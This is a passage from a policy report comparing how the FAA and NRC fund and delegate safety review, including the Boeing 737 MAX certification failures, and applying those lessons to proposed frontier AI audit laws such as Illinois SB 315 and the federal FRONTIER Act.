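The regulator would also have to decide which changes need a new review. A drug's active ingredient stays the same after approval, but developers keep changing their models. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding about one version of a model should not carry over to an updated one without reassessment. Repeating the full review for every update would take far too many evaluators. The regulator could instead adapt FDA's system of supplements, requiring a full review for each major new model and a shorter one for later changes. But a small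 change can matter a lot if, for example, it weakens the safeguards that stop a model from helping with a biological weapon. A developer could also divide a major upgrade into several small ones to avoid the full review, unless the regulator counted their combined effect.

Some dangers will appear only after release, and Kalkar and colleagues want verification to continue while the system is in use. A yearly charge for each model a developer keeps available, like FDA's annual programme fee, could pay for tests of updates and investigations of incidents. The charge would also give the developer a reason to retire old models that few people use but that evaluators would still have to monitor.

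## Aircraft and nuclear reactors: delegated testing and fee-funded regulators

The FDA's own staff judge whether a company's trials show that a drug is safe. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which is funded by taxes, authorizes manufacturers' employees to make many of the equivalent judgments on its behalf. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power plants, reviews applications with its own staff and must recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates.

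### How a manufacturer approves its own aircraft

A new airliner needs several approvals. A type certificate confirms that the design meets the safety rules, and a production certificate confirms that the factory can build it correctly and consistently. An airworthiness certificate, issued for each finished aircraft, confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

The manufacturer runs the tests for all of these. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), it can also decide whether some of the results are good enough. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026), a post on a travel blog, describes how this works at Boeing:

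1. The FAA sets the safety standards and chooses which decisions to delegate.
2. Boeing's ordinary engineers and production staff supply the data.
3. A separate ODA unit inside Boeing decides whether the data show that the aircraft complies.
4. The FAA supervises and audits the unit.

Members of the unit legally represent the FAA, but Boeing employs and pays them. This goes further than auditee-pays, because Boeing influences its reviewers' salaries and careers every day, whereas a polluting plant in Gujarat could replace a strict auditor the following year. The FAA's main protection is that it can take back the delegated work.

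The FAA delegates partly because it has too few people to do the work itself. The blog View from the Wing puts the number of FAA certification engineers at roughly 400, compared with at least 40,000 engineers at Boeing. Those figures are rough, but a review by the Transportation Department's inspector general also found a shortage. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had just 47 employees, according to World of Aviation's account of the review. The FAA also delegates because the people who designed a flight-control system usually understand it best.

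The way the FAA is funded does little to relieve the shortage. Most of its money comes from taxes on airline tickets, air freight and aviation fuel, and the rest from general taxation. The agency doesn't normally bill an American manufacturer for reviewing a design, so a large new application brings no extra money for reviewers. Delegation shifts some of the cost to the manufacturer, which pays the ODA unit's salaries, but it also gives the manufacturer some control over the review.

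### What the FAA didn't know about the 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX as an update of an aircraft that airlines already flew, and wanted their pilots to fly it without expensive simulator training. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without the pilot's command.

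The failure developed in stages:

1. The FAA delegated approval of the safety assessment that covered MCAS to Boeing's ODA unit.
2. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful and extended it to low speeds. The FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash.
3. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a malfunction. In a simulator in 2012, one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond, compared with the four seconds that official guidance assumed. Boeing didn't tell the FAA about this result, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).
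4. The FAA agreed to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, without knowing how powerful the software had become.
5. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight, and the aircraft crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA then estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nothing changed. The agency reminded pilots of the emergency procedure but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar malfunction, killing all 157 people on board. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and the FAA didn't let it fly again until November 2020.

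In its report on the 737 MAX, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed production pressure, faulty assumptions, concealment, conflicts of interest among Boeing employees who represented the FAA, and Boeing's influence over the agency (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). The committee called the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient" in both the report and *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020).

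Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, working for its Republican chairman, also criticised both Boeing and the FAA. They found that after the crashes, while the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again, Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests of pilots' reaction times. They also found that senior FAA officials might have obstructed the inspector general.

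The inspector general's audit is in some ways more worrying than either report, because it found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, and that process was poor at examining new technology in an existing type of aircraft. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, reported the auditors' view that "much work remains", even after the FAA's changes since the crashes.

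An industry levy could have paid for many more than 47 people to oversee Boeing. The larger staff might have asked more questions about MCAS, but they couldn't have read a test result that Boeing never sent. A levy also couldn't have stopped Boeing's managers from putting pressure on the ODA unit. Solving these problems required a duty to disclose and protection for the reviewers.

Boeing also had strong financial reasons to avoid a crash, and the grounding cost it billions of dollars. But its assumption about pilots' reactions led it to underestimate the danger. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, this kind of optimism weakens liability.

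An AI developer could repeat the second stage of this failure by giving a model new tools or more freedom to act after an evaluator has finished testing it. A law that delegated testing to developers could require them to report such changes and leave the testing of new capabilities to outside testers.

### Reform, and the return of delegated work

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems like MCAS. The FAA must approve new members of ODA units, and companies may not interfere with their work. The agency also can't delegate decisions about certain critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

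Congress therefore kept delegation but restricted it. Under the Act, Boeing continued to pay its own reviewers, and an expert panel that the Act created reported in 2024 that members of Boeing's ODA unit could still face retaliation.

The FAA made separate changes to the last step, the airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft. It never withdrew Boeing's whole authorization:

| Date | Change |
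|---|---|
| November 2019 | FAA staff take over certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft |
| February 2022 | They take over certificates for new 787s, because of production faults |
| May 2025 | The FAA renews Boeing's ODA for three years |
| September 2025 | Boeing and the FAA begin issuing certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks |
| July 2026 | Boeing regains the right to issue certificates for all new aircraft of both types |

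FAA officials had tried to return some of this work earlier, in August 2023. View from the Wing reports that the inspector general found they had used no objective criteria and had based their case for the 787 on only three inspections. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight.

FAA staff were signing the certificates for every new MAX at the time, so taking this job away from Boeing didn't prevent the accident. The bolts that should have held the panel were missing, which an inspector couldn't easily have seen in the finished cabin. The FAA now argues that if Boeing issues the final certificates, government inspectors can spend more time on earlier stages of production, where they can catch such faults.

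The FAA limited MAX production after the accident. It also sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024, including those related to the accident, according to Fortune (2025). A single airliner sells for many times that sum, so the production limit probably gave Boeing a much stronger reason to improve than the fines did.

The alternating weeks worked as a kind of trial. FAA (2026) announced that production quality findings were "comparable" whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates. This comparison is better evidence than three inspections, because both groups examined aircraft from the same factories during the same months. But the announcement gives no numbers, and Boeing knew that its future authority depended on the result. In Gujarat, by contrast, the researchers learned most from checks that the auditors didn't expect. The comparison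 would also miss any fault that neither group could see in a finished aircraft.

Boeing still can't approve a new version of the MAX by itself. The FAA certified the design of the smaller 737-7 on 3 August 2026, as Boeing (2026) announced.

### The case for delegation

Aviation's safety record is the best argument for delegation. The large American passenger airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without an accident that killed more than one person, while manufacturers made many official safety decisions. The collision that ended this run involved a military helicopter, not a badly designed airliner. An HSToday article about the FAA's handling of the MAX also describes the agency's historical safety record as excellent.

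The American figures leave out the two MAX crashes because both airlines were foreign. They also reflect pilot training, air traffic control, maintenance and careful investigation of past accidents, so nobody can say how much delegation contributed. But they make it hard to argue that delegated testing always fails. Banning delegation would force the FAA either to hire thousands of specialists, many of them from manufacturers, or to approve improvements more slowly.

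Delegation has worked best where engineers understand the risks well and a long record of flights can expose mistakes. MCAS was new, and the people assessing it misjudged how pilots would respond. Frontier AI is more like MCAS than like a routine change to a wing, because evaluators have little experience of how each new model behaves and no agreed standard for what counts as safe. Like the FAA, an AI regulator would also be tempted to delegate because most of the experts work for the companies it regulates.

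### How the nuclear regulator bills the industry

A company that wants to build a reactor also analyses and tests its own design, but staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decide whether the evidence is good enough. A 2019 law requires the NRC to recover about 100% of its budget from applicants and licence holders, except for certain activities that taxpayers fund. Its budget for the 2026 financial year was $971.5 million. After excluding $152.6 million for those activities and making small billing adjustments, it had to recover $818.8 million, according to its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

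The NRC charges user fees for work it does for a particular company, such as reviewing an application or inspecting a plant. These fees should bring in $188.2 million. The standard rate is $337 an hour, which covers the reviewer's salary and a share of the agency's overheads. An industry-wide levy of annual fees supplies the other $630.6 million, or 77% of the total, and pays for work that no single company requested, such as research and new rules.

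The hourly charge gives companies some reason to behave well, unlike the flat levy in the earlier example. An applicant that submits a clear, complete application can save money because reviewers spend fewer hours on it, and a plant that needs extra inspections pays more. But the charge can also discourage a company from asking the regulator for advice, and it gives the regulator little financial reason to finish quickly.

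The NRC charges an annual fee of $5,554,000 for each operating reactor, plus $325,000 towards the oversight of spent fuel and closed reactors. It calculates the main fee by dividing $527.6 million equally among 95 reactors.

### Why each bill rises when a licensee leaves

If five of the 95 reactors closed and the agency's costs stayed the same, the other 90 would each owe $5.86 million, about $308,000 more than now. Because the Palisades plant in Michigan returned to operating status, each of the other 94 reactors owes about $59,000 less than it would without the plant.

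The NRC's fees for industrial and medical users of radioactive materials show the same effect. Connecticut took over the regulation of its own users in 2025, which reduced the number of NRC licence holders in this group from about 2,300 to 2,200. The total the NRC had to collect from the group rose by 1.3%, but the average bill rose by about 6%. The annual fee for a typical industrial radiography company rose from $31,700 to $34,300. A larger share of transport costs also contributed to the increases.

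Congress has required that, as far as practicable, the annual fee for a power reactor not exceed its 2015 level adjusted for inflation, which is now $6.537 million. At today's costs, the fee would exceed that limit if the number of reactors fell to 80. The NRC would then have to cut its costs or ask for public money.

The agency has also shrunk with the industry. According to Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), a group that promotes advanced reactors, the agency's budget had fallen by more than 30% since the mid-2010s because plants closed and fewer companies applied for licences, and it had 25% fewer staff. The group argues that dependence on fees leaves too little money for research and makes it harder to prepare staff for new kinds of applications before they arrive.

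This problem would be worse for AI oversight because there are so few frontier developers. If five developers shared a $40 million levy equally and one left, each of the others would owe $10 million instead of $8 million. If the levy were charged in proportion to revenue and a developer with 40% of the industry's sales left, the others' bills would rise by two thirds. The regulator could reduce the increase by keeping a reserve, or taxpayers could cover the regulator's fixed costs.

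### Lower fees for small reactors

Several companies want to build small modular reactors from factory-made sections. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2016) explained that these reactors might need less oversight than a full-size plant but would have owed the same annual fee. The agency therefore set their fees on a sliding scale based on thermal power, the heat a reactor produces.

The scale adds together the power of all the small reactors on a site. eCFR's *Annual fees* gives the formula. Using the 2026 fees, with P for the site's power in megawatts, the annual charge is:

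- $98,200 for sites up to 20 megawatts;
- $98,200 + $493 × (P − 20) between 20 and 250 megawatts;
- $211,600 + $3,053 × (P − 250) between 250 and 2,000 megawatts;
- $5,554,000, the full fee, between 2,000 and 4,500 megawatts.

| Thermal power of the site | Annual fee | Fee per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 20 megawatts | $98,200 | $4,910 |
| 100 megawatts | $137,600 | $1,376 |
| 250 megawatts | $211,600 | $846 |
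| 1,000 megawatts | $2,501,200 | $2,501 |
| 2,000 megawatts | $5,554,000 | $2,777 |
| 4,500 megawatts | $5,554,000 | $1,234 |

A 100-megawatt site would pay about 2.5% of the full fee, which removes most of the obstacle a flat charge would create. But a 1,000-megawatt site would pay about three times as much per megawatt as a 250-megawatt one, so companies might choose a size partly to reduce their fees. No small modular reactor was operating in the United States when the NRC set the 2026 fees, so nobody has yet paid under the scale. Charges on small AI developers could follow a similar scale, although the computing used to train a model may predict a regulator's workload less well than a reactor's size does.

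### The first applicant pays for the lesson

The annual fee begins only once a reactor is running, but the hourly charges begin much earlier. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance argues that these open-ended hourly charges discourage new companies, which must pay them before earning any revenue.

A company with an unfamiliar design also pays for the time NRC staff spend learning how to assess it. As an illustration, suppose the first review of a new type of reactor takes 100,000 hours, including 60,000 spent developing methods and guidance that staff can reuse. At $337 an hour, the first applicant would pay $33.7 million. A rival with a similar design would then need only 40,000 hours and pay $13.5 million.

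The second applicant saves $20.2 million by letting someone else go first. If waiting would cost it $12 million in lost profit, it waits. If every company makes the same calculation, none applies and the regulator never learns. The companies are free riding again, this time to avoid the cost of training a regulator rather than the cost of shared tools.

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 reduces the problem by giving applicants for advanced reactors a lower rate, now $154 an hour. This rate covers the salaries of the reactor programme staff who do the work, but not most of the agency's overheads. The first company in the example would pay $15.4 million and the second $6.2 million. Waiting would save $9.2 million in fees but still cost $12 million in profit, so the company would apply now.

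Taxpayers cover the missing overheads, which came to $19.4 million in the 2026 budget. They also pay $19.2 million for general preparation for advanced reactors, such as developing rules, so the NRC doesn't charge the first applicant for that work. The Act also authorized prizes that could repay the licensing costs of certain first movers, if Congress provides the money.

Being first also benefits a company, which can reach customers before its rivals and reuse its own approved design at other sites. The NRC sets lower limits on some fees when an application relies on an approved design. Competitors clearly benefit only from what the NRC's staff learn about the technology in general.

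An AI developer could face the same problem if it had to pay by the hour for official testing. Evaluators might need months to design a test for the first model with a new capability, and could then reuse that test on every rival's model. A pooled levy would be a fairer way to fund the design work, while each developer could still pay for the hours spent testing its own model.

### Limits on the cost of a review

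President Trump ordered the NRC in May 2025 to set fixed deadlines for its decisions and limit its charges. From 1 October 2026, the agency must set a maximum fee for each licensing review when it accepts the application. It can raise the maximum only if the applicant causes a substantial delay or a significant increase in the work. If the review costs more than the maximum for any other reason, neither the applicant nor other licence holders pay the difference.

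The limit makes costs easier to predict and stops the NRC from billing for every extra hour. But a reviewer who finds something troubling near the limit may have to do work that the agency can't charge for. Some companies and groups commenting on the plan warned that staff might avoid activities likely to exceed the limit and that applicants might respond slowly. The NRC disagreed and predicted that staff would identify important safety issues earlier. It also promised to continue any review that went over the limit.

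Research on FDA deadlines gives some reason for concern, because approvals made just before a deadline were followed by more safety problems. The NRC plans to set its own deadlines in a separate rule, and would stop charging an applicant once a deadline had passed, unless the applicant caused the delay. Both limits put pressure on the regulator to finish, so a good test of the policy would be whether designs whose reviews came close to either limit later have more problems than other designs.

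### Why the two regulators can't settle the argument

Comparing aviation with nuclear power can't show whether funding regulators through taxes or industry charges leads to better oversight. The FAA delegates many findings while the NRC makes them itself, so any difference in results could come from delegation rather than funding. The industries also differ in how many products they make, what kinds of accidents they risk and how often they introduce new designs.

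Congress has repeatedly changed the share of the NRC's budget that must come from fees, but serious accidents are too rare to show whether these changes made reactors safer. The share was 33% in 1987 and about 100% from 1991, then fell to 90% by 2005 before rising again. The worst accident at an American commercial reactor, at Three Mile Island in 1979, happened before annual fees began.

The two cases give clearer evidence on narrower questions. The FAA's experience shows that a regulator can have legal power over a product but lack the information to use it. The NRC's experience shows that charging companies for the full cost of reviews makes it harder for those with unfamiliar designs to enter the market, unless someone else pays for part of the work.

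Industry funding also hasn't protected the NRC's workforce. Congress still sets the agency's budget, and many employees left in 2025 under a government-wide programme that encouraged federal workers to resign. The 2026 budget provided for about 121 fewer full-time staff doing direct regulatory work. Having fewer staff saved money on salaries, but the cost of offices, computers and administration hardly changed. The agency spread that cost over 8.7% fewer working hours, which was the main reason its standard hourly rate rose from $318 to $337.

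## Audits that AI developers must buy: Illinois and the FRONTIER Act

AI developers can still choose whether to let outsiders review their work, because no law requires them to honor their agreements to host embedded evaluators or to follow the White House document of September 2026.

Illinois will be the first state to require outside audits, starting in 2028. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would go further by making the largest developers hire a federally licensed reviewer. Under both, the developer would choose and pay the reviewer.

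### What Illinois will require

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It passed despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audit requirement applies to "large frontier developers", meaning those that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

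The Act mainly addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition would not cover a chatbot that gave bad medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time.

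From 1 January 2028, each large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists ten topics that the framework must address, including review before release, the security of the model's files and risk thresholds, which the developer sets itself.

The audit requirement starts on the same day or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Every year, an independent auditor must check whether the developer complied with the Act and assess its internal controls. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied, explains any deviations and recommends improvements.

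This is a compliance audit, so it need not include any test of a model. The Act therefore makes developers more likely to keep their promises but does little to make them promise stricter measures.

Auditors must have technical expertise in frontier model safety, and the Act requires screening for conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy with its own redactions, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

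Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. A first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million. The Act bans retaliation against employees who report violations and requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting process. Directors and officers must receive a summary of these reports every quarter, which would make it harder for them to claim later that they had not been told.

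### California has the reviewers but not the duty

California's SB 53 uses the same thresholds for models and revenue as the Illinois Act, but doesn't require an audit. It also gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, compared with 72 hours in Illinois.

SB 813 lets California designate independent verification organizations (IVOs) but doesn't require any developer to hire one. Illinois requires developers to buy an audit but has no similar system for designating auditors. A developer could hire a California-designated IVO for its Illinois audit if the IVO met the Illinois requirements, but it could also choose a less demanding auditor.

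### How the FRONTIER Act would work

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two kinds of review, which the table compares with the Illinois audit. Developers in the highest tier would have to buy both.

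| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must buy it | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years |
| Main question | Did the developer comply with the Act? | Did the developer follow its own framework? | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? |
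| Reviewer | Independent third party with relevant expertise | Independent third party with relevant expertise | IVO with a federal licence |
| Frequency | Every year | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who gets the report first | The developer | The developer | The developer and the government, at the same time |
| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

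The spending test matters because a developer can train a dangerous model before earning much. A start-up that had $100 million of revenue and spent $2 billion on AI over three years would need an audit under the federal bill but not in Illinois. A company that earned $600 million a year but spent only $500 million on AI over the same period would need one in Illinois but not under the federal bill.

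For the annual audit, neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the results. The auditor would get timely access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needed. But the developer could require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and restrict copying and note-taking. Some of these restrictions would protect valuable secrets, but an auditor who can't take notes would struggle to defend a critical report.

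The IVO would have the broader job of judging whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, including for unreleased models that the company used internally. The bill doesn't expressly require the IVO to run its own evaluations. However, to get a licence, an applicant would have to submit a plan setting out its benchmarks and methods, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find the plan adequate. So the amount of testing would depend largely on which plans the Under Secretary accepted.

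The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and would have to review them at least once a year. This could fix the main weakness of the Illinois audit, which is that a developer can pass by promising very little.

The Under Secretary would have 180 days from the bill's enactment to write the licensing rules, and developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the first one with enough capacity received its licence. If the rules took the full 180 days and that licence came three months later, developers would have about 21 months from enactment to hire an IVO. If no IVO with enough capacity were ever licensed, the requirement would never take effect.

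### When benefits outweigh the risk

The IVO would judge a developer's safeguards against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as safeguards adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test compares the benefits of the whole model with its risk. It would be more useful to ask whether another safeguard would be worth its cost.

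The earlier example of the $10 million test worth $20 million to society shows the difference. Without the test, the 3% chance of a $2 billion harm amounts to $60 million of expected harm. If the model's expected benefits were $100 million, they would outweigh that harm, so an IVO could find the safeguards acceptable even though the developer had skipped a test worth twice its cost.

A more useful model would also meet the standard more easily. A developer that expected its model to speed up medical research could claim billions of dollars in benefits, and the IVO would have trouble disproving the claim. The Under Secretary could reduce the problem by including specific tests in the minimum requirements for frameworks.

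### What could follow a bad report

A developer would have 14 days after receiving an assessment to describe how it was responding to the IVO's recommendations. The IVO would then have seven days to give its opinion on whether the response was adequate. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer would have to send the government a summary that included this opinion, and publish a redacted version of the report.

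The developer could release a model without first getting a favorable report. If reports came six months apart, a developer that released a model every six weeks could release four between reports. If the IVO concluded that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, for example because a new model had unexpected abilities, it would have to send a supplemental report within seven days. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time.

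But the bill doesn't directly require the developer to follow the recommendations. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action was compulsory. If those rules were weak, a developer could reply to a report of inadequate safeguards without fixing them.

The bill would give the government a stronger power for urgent cases. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict or suspend the model's development, release or internal use:

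- A provisional order could last up to 45 days. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there was no time.
- The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order.
- A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it, but only after making new findings.

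A developer that broke an order could be fined up to $10 million a day. A developer with $40 billion of annual revenue takes in about $110 million a day, so the fine alone might not deter it. But courts would have to order compliance once the government proved a violation, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

The scope of this power is unclear. The bill defines an "imminent" catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk need only be a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. A broad reading would let the Secretary act against any model that currently posed such a risk, even if nobody expected a disaster soon, while a narrow reading would prevent action against many models with inadequate safeguards. Courts would probably have to decide which reading was right, perhaps while an order was in force.

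### Whether the fines are large enough

In the earlier example, the developer would run the thorough test only if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection reached $8 million. Illinois caps a single fine at $3 million, which is too low even if the attorney general catches every violation. A developer with no previous violations could be fined at most $1 million for the first and $3 million for each one after that, so it would have to commit four before its total fines could exceed $8 million.

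The FRONTIER Act's daily fines could reach $365 million over a year. The chance of detection would then need to be only

$8 million ÷ $365 million, or about 2.2%.

If the violation lasted only 30 days, the maximum penalty would be $30 million and the chance would need to be about 27%. A court could impose much less.

However, either law would fine a developer only for breaking a legal duty, such as the duty to follow its own framework, and not simply for skipping a thorough test. Under the federal bill, a developer that promised the $10 million test and didn't run it could face the full daily fine, while one that promised a $1 million test and ran it would face no fine. Higher fines could encourage developers to make vaguer promises, unless the Under Secretary's minimum requirements prevented this.

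Fines work better against a developer that buys no audit, because anyone can see that the report is missing. Suppose an audit in Illinois cost $2 million. A developer that skipped its first audit would save $1 million even after paying the maximum fine, but skipping each later audit would cost it up to $1 million more than complying. Bad publicity would probably matter more to a large company than either sum.

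Employees are often the most likely to know that a test was superficial, so protecting them raises the chance of detection. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill would let any member of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially, but a poor test that had not yet led to an incident would not qualify.

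### Reviewers whom the developer hires

The main criticism of both laws is that developers would choose and pay their own auditors. Similar arrangements led to false pollution reports in Gujarat and higher credit ratings for bonds.

A ban on results-based pay helps only a little. Suppose a reviewer earns $20 million a year from each of two developers. Neither developer can offer a bonus for a good report, but either can take its $20 million elsewhere the next year. The bill doesn't limit how long an IVO can serve the same developer or stop a developer from replacing a strict IVO. Its ban on results-based pay covers only the annual auditor, and the Under Secretary would have to write the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs.

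Supporters can reply that licensing makes an IVO answer to the government as well as to its client. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that departed seriously from its plan, lost its independence or used obsolete methods. An IVO could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This rule would give IVOs a reason to record every weakness they found. Their reports might become long and defensive, but that would be better than leaving out serious problems.

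Gujarat's auditors also needed certification, so its experience suggests that licensing alone is not enough. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by letting the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings. If a different IVO did this assessment without warning, it would resemble the repeat checks that made Gujarat's auditors more honest. But the bill doesn't specify who would choose the second IVO, and a developer that chose both could pick two lenient ones.

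Lawsuits would give IVOs little reason to be careful, because the bill would protect them from almost all claims over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and could sue only over death or serious physical injury. One reasonable argument for this protection is that an IVO with $50 million of assets could not pay for a $2 billion disaster, and fear of bankruptcy might keep good organizations out of the market. But careless IVOs would have less to lose, so the government would need to supervise IVOs more closely.

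Supporters of private reviewers usually argue that they can hire experts and update their tests faster than a government agency can, but private expertise is also scarce. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who wants compulsory government reviews before release, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace those reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His point about clearances is strongest for tests involving weapons, because the most realistic questions may be classified.

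The bill would also need government experts to decide whether an IVO's methods were good enough. Its only fee on developers would cover the cost of registering them, so Congress would have to fund this work another way. The PCAOB has more than 800 employees to oversee audit firms that work to established accounting rules. An Under Secretary with a small staff would find it much harder to recognize when an AI evaluation was reassuring but inadequate.

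Congress could reduce the conflict of interest without creating a levy. It could let the Under Secretary choose a licensed IVO for each developer and set the fee, which the developer would still pay, much as Britain's financial regulator can appoint a "skilled person". The bill requires the Government Accountability Office to report annually on the IVO market, which could show whether this change was necessary, but by then developers and IVOs might be used to choosing each other.

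### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has proposed a voluntary alternative in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would authorize and oversee private bodies that certify frontier developers. Developers that chose to be certified would receive protection from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models.

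This approach is attractive because developers would have a reason to seek scrutiny instead of resisting it. Certifiers could also try different methods, and the government would not have to write one detailed standard for a technology that changes every few months.

How many developers joined would depend on how much they feared lawsuits. The developer in the earlier example expects to pay $200 million if the $2 billion harm occurs. If all of that would come from lawsuits over misuse, protection is worth $6 million at a 3% risk. That is less than the $10 million cost of the thorough test, so the developer would not join if certification required that test. If a certifier accepted the $1 million shallow test, the developer would gain $5 million by joining. Developers would therefore look for lenient certifiers, and the government would have to stop certifiers from competing to be the most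 lenient.

If the developer expected to pay for the whole $2 billion harm, protection would be worth $60 million and it would readily pay for the thorough test. So the proposal works best where liability is already strong, which is also where victims would give up the most. Certified developers would have less reason to do more than the certifier required, which would remove the advantage Shavell sees in combining regulation with liability. A reckless developer with few assets could also choose not to seek certification.

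### Which state laws would survive

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers about risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the Illinois Act and SB 53 among the bill's targets. States could still pass laws on other subjects, such as protecting children.

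The bill's ban on state rules would have left gaps. A company with $600 million of annual revenue but only $500 million of AI spending over three years would no longer have needed an audit in Illinois, and would not have needed a federal one. The bill also did not delay the ban, though it gave developers up to a year to publish a federal framework. California's existing requirements could therefore have lapsed months before federal ones replaced them.

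Technology companies want a single national standard. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for small businesses (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That argument is weaker for frontier audits because they apply only to companies with large revenues or budgets, and because the states have copied much of one another's wording. Illinois will accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of its own if that standard requires audits at least as rigorous, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

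On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill under which states could keep laws that protect the public more than the federal law does. The revision would also add audits of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Ten days later, she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

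The July bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Democrats will then control both chambers, which improves the prospects of Trahan's version, but another bill could advance instead. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who will join the House leadership in January, is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. He also wants to let states go further than the federal rules.

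Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that letting states keep stronger laws raises the question of who decides which laws are stronger. The Illinois audit would clearly add protection when the federal bill didn't cover a company. If a company already had to hire a licensed IVO, a second audit in Illinois might catch something the IVO missed, or might only repeat its paperwork. A developer could argue in court that the Illinois audit was only repetition, and might delay it while the case continued.

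## Government testing on public budgets: the British and American AI institutes

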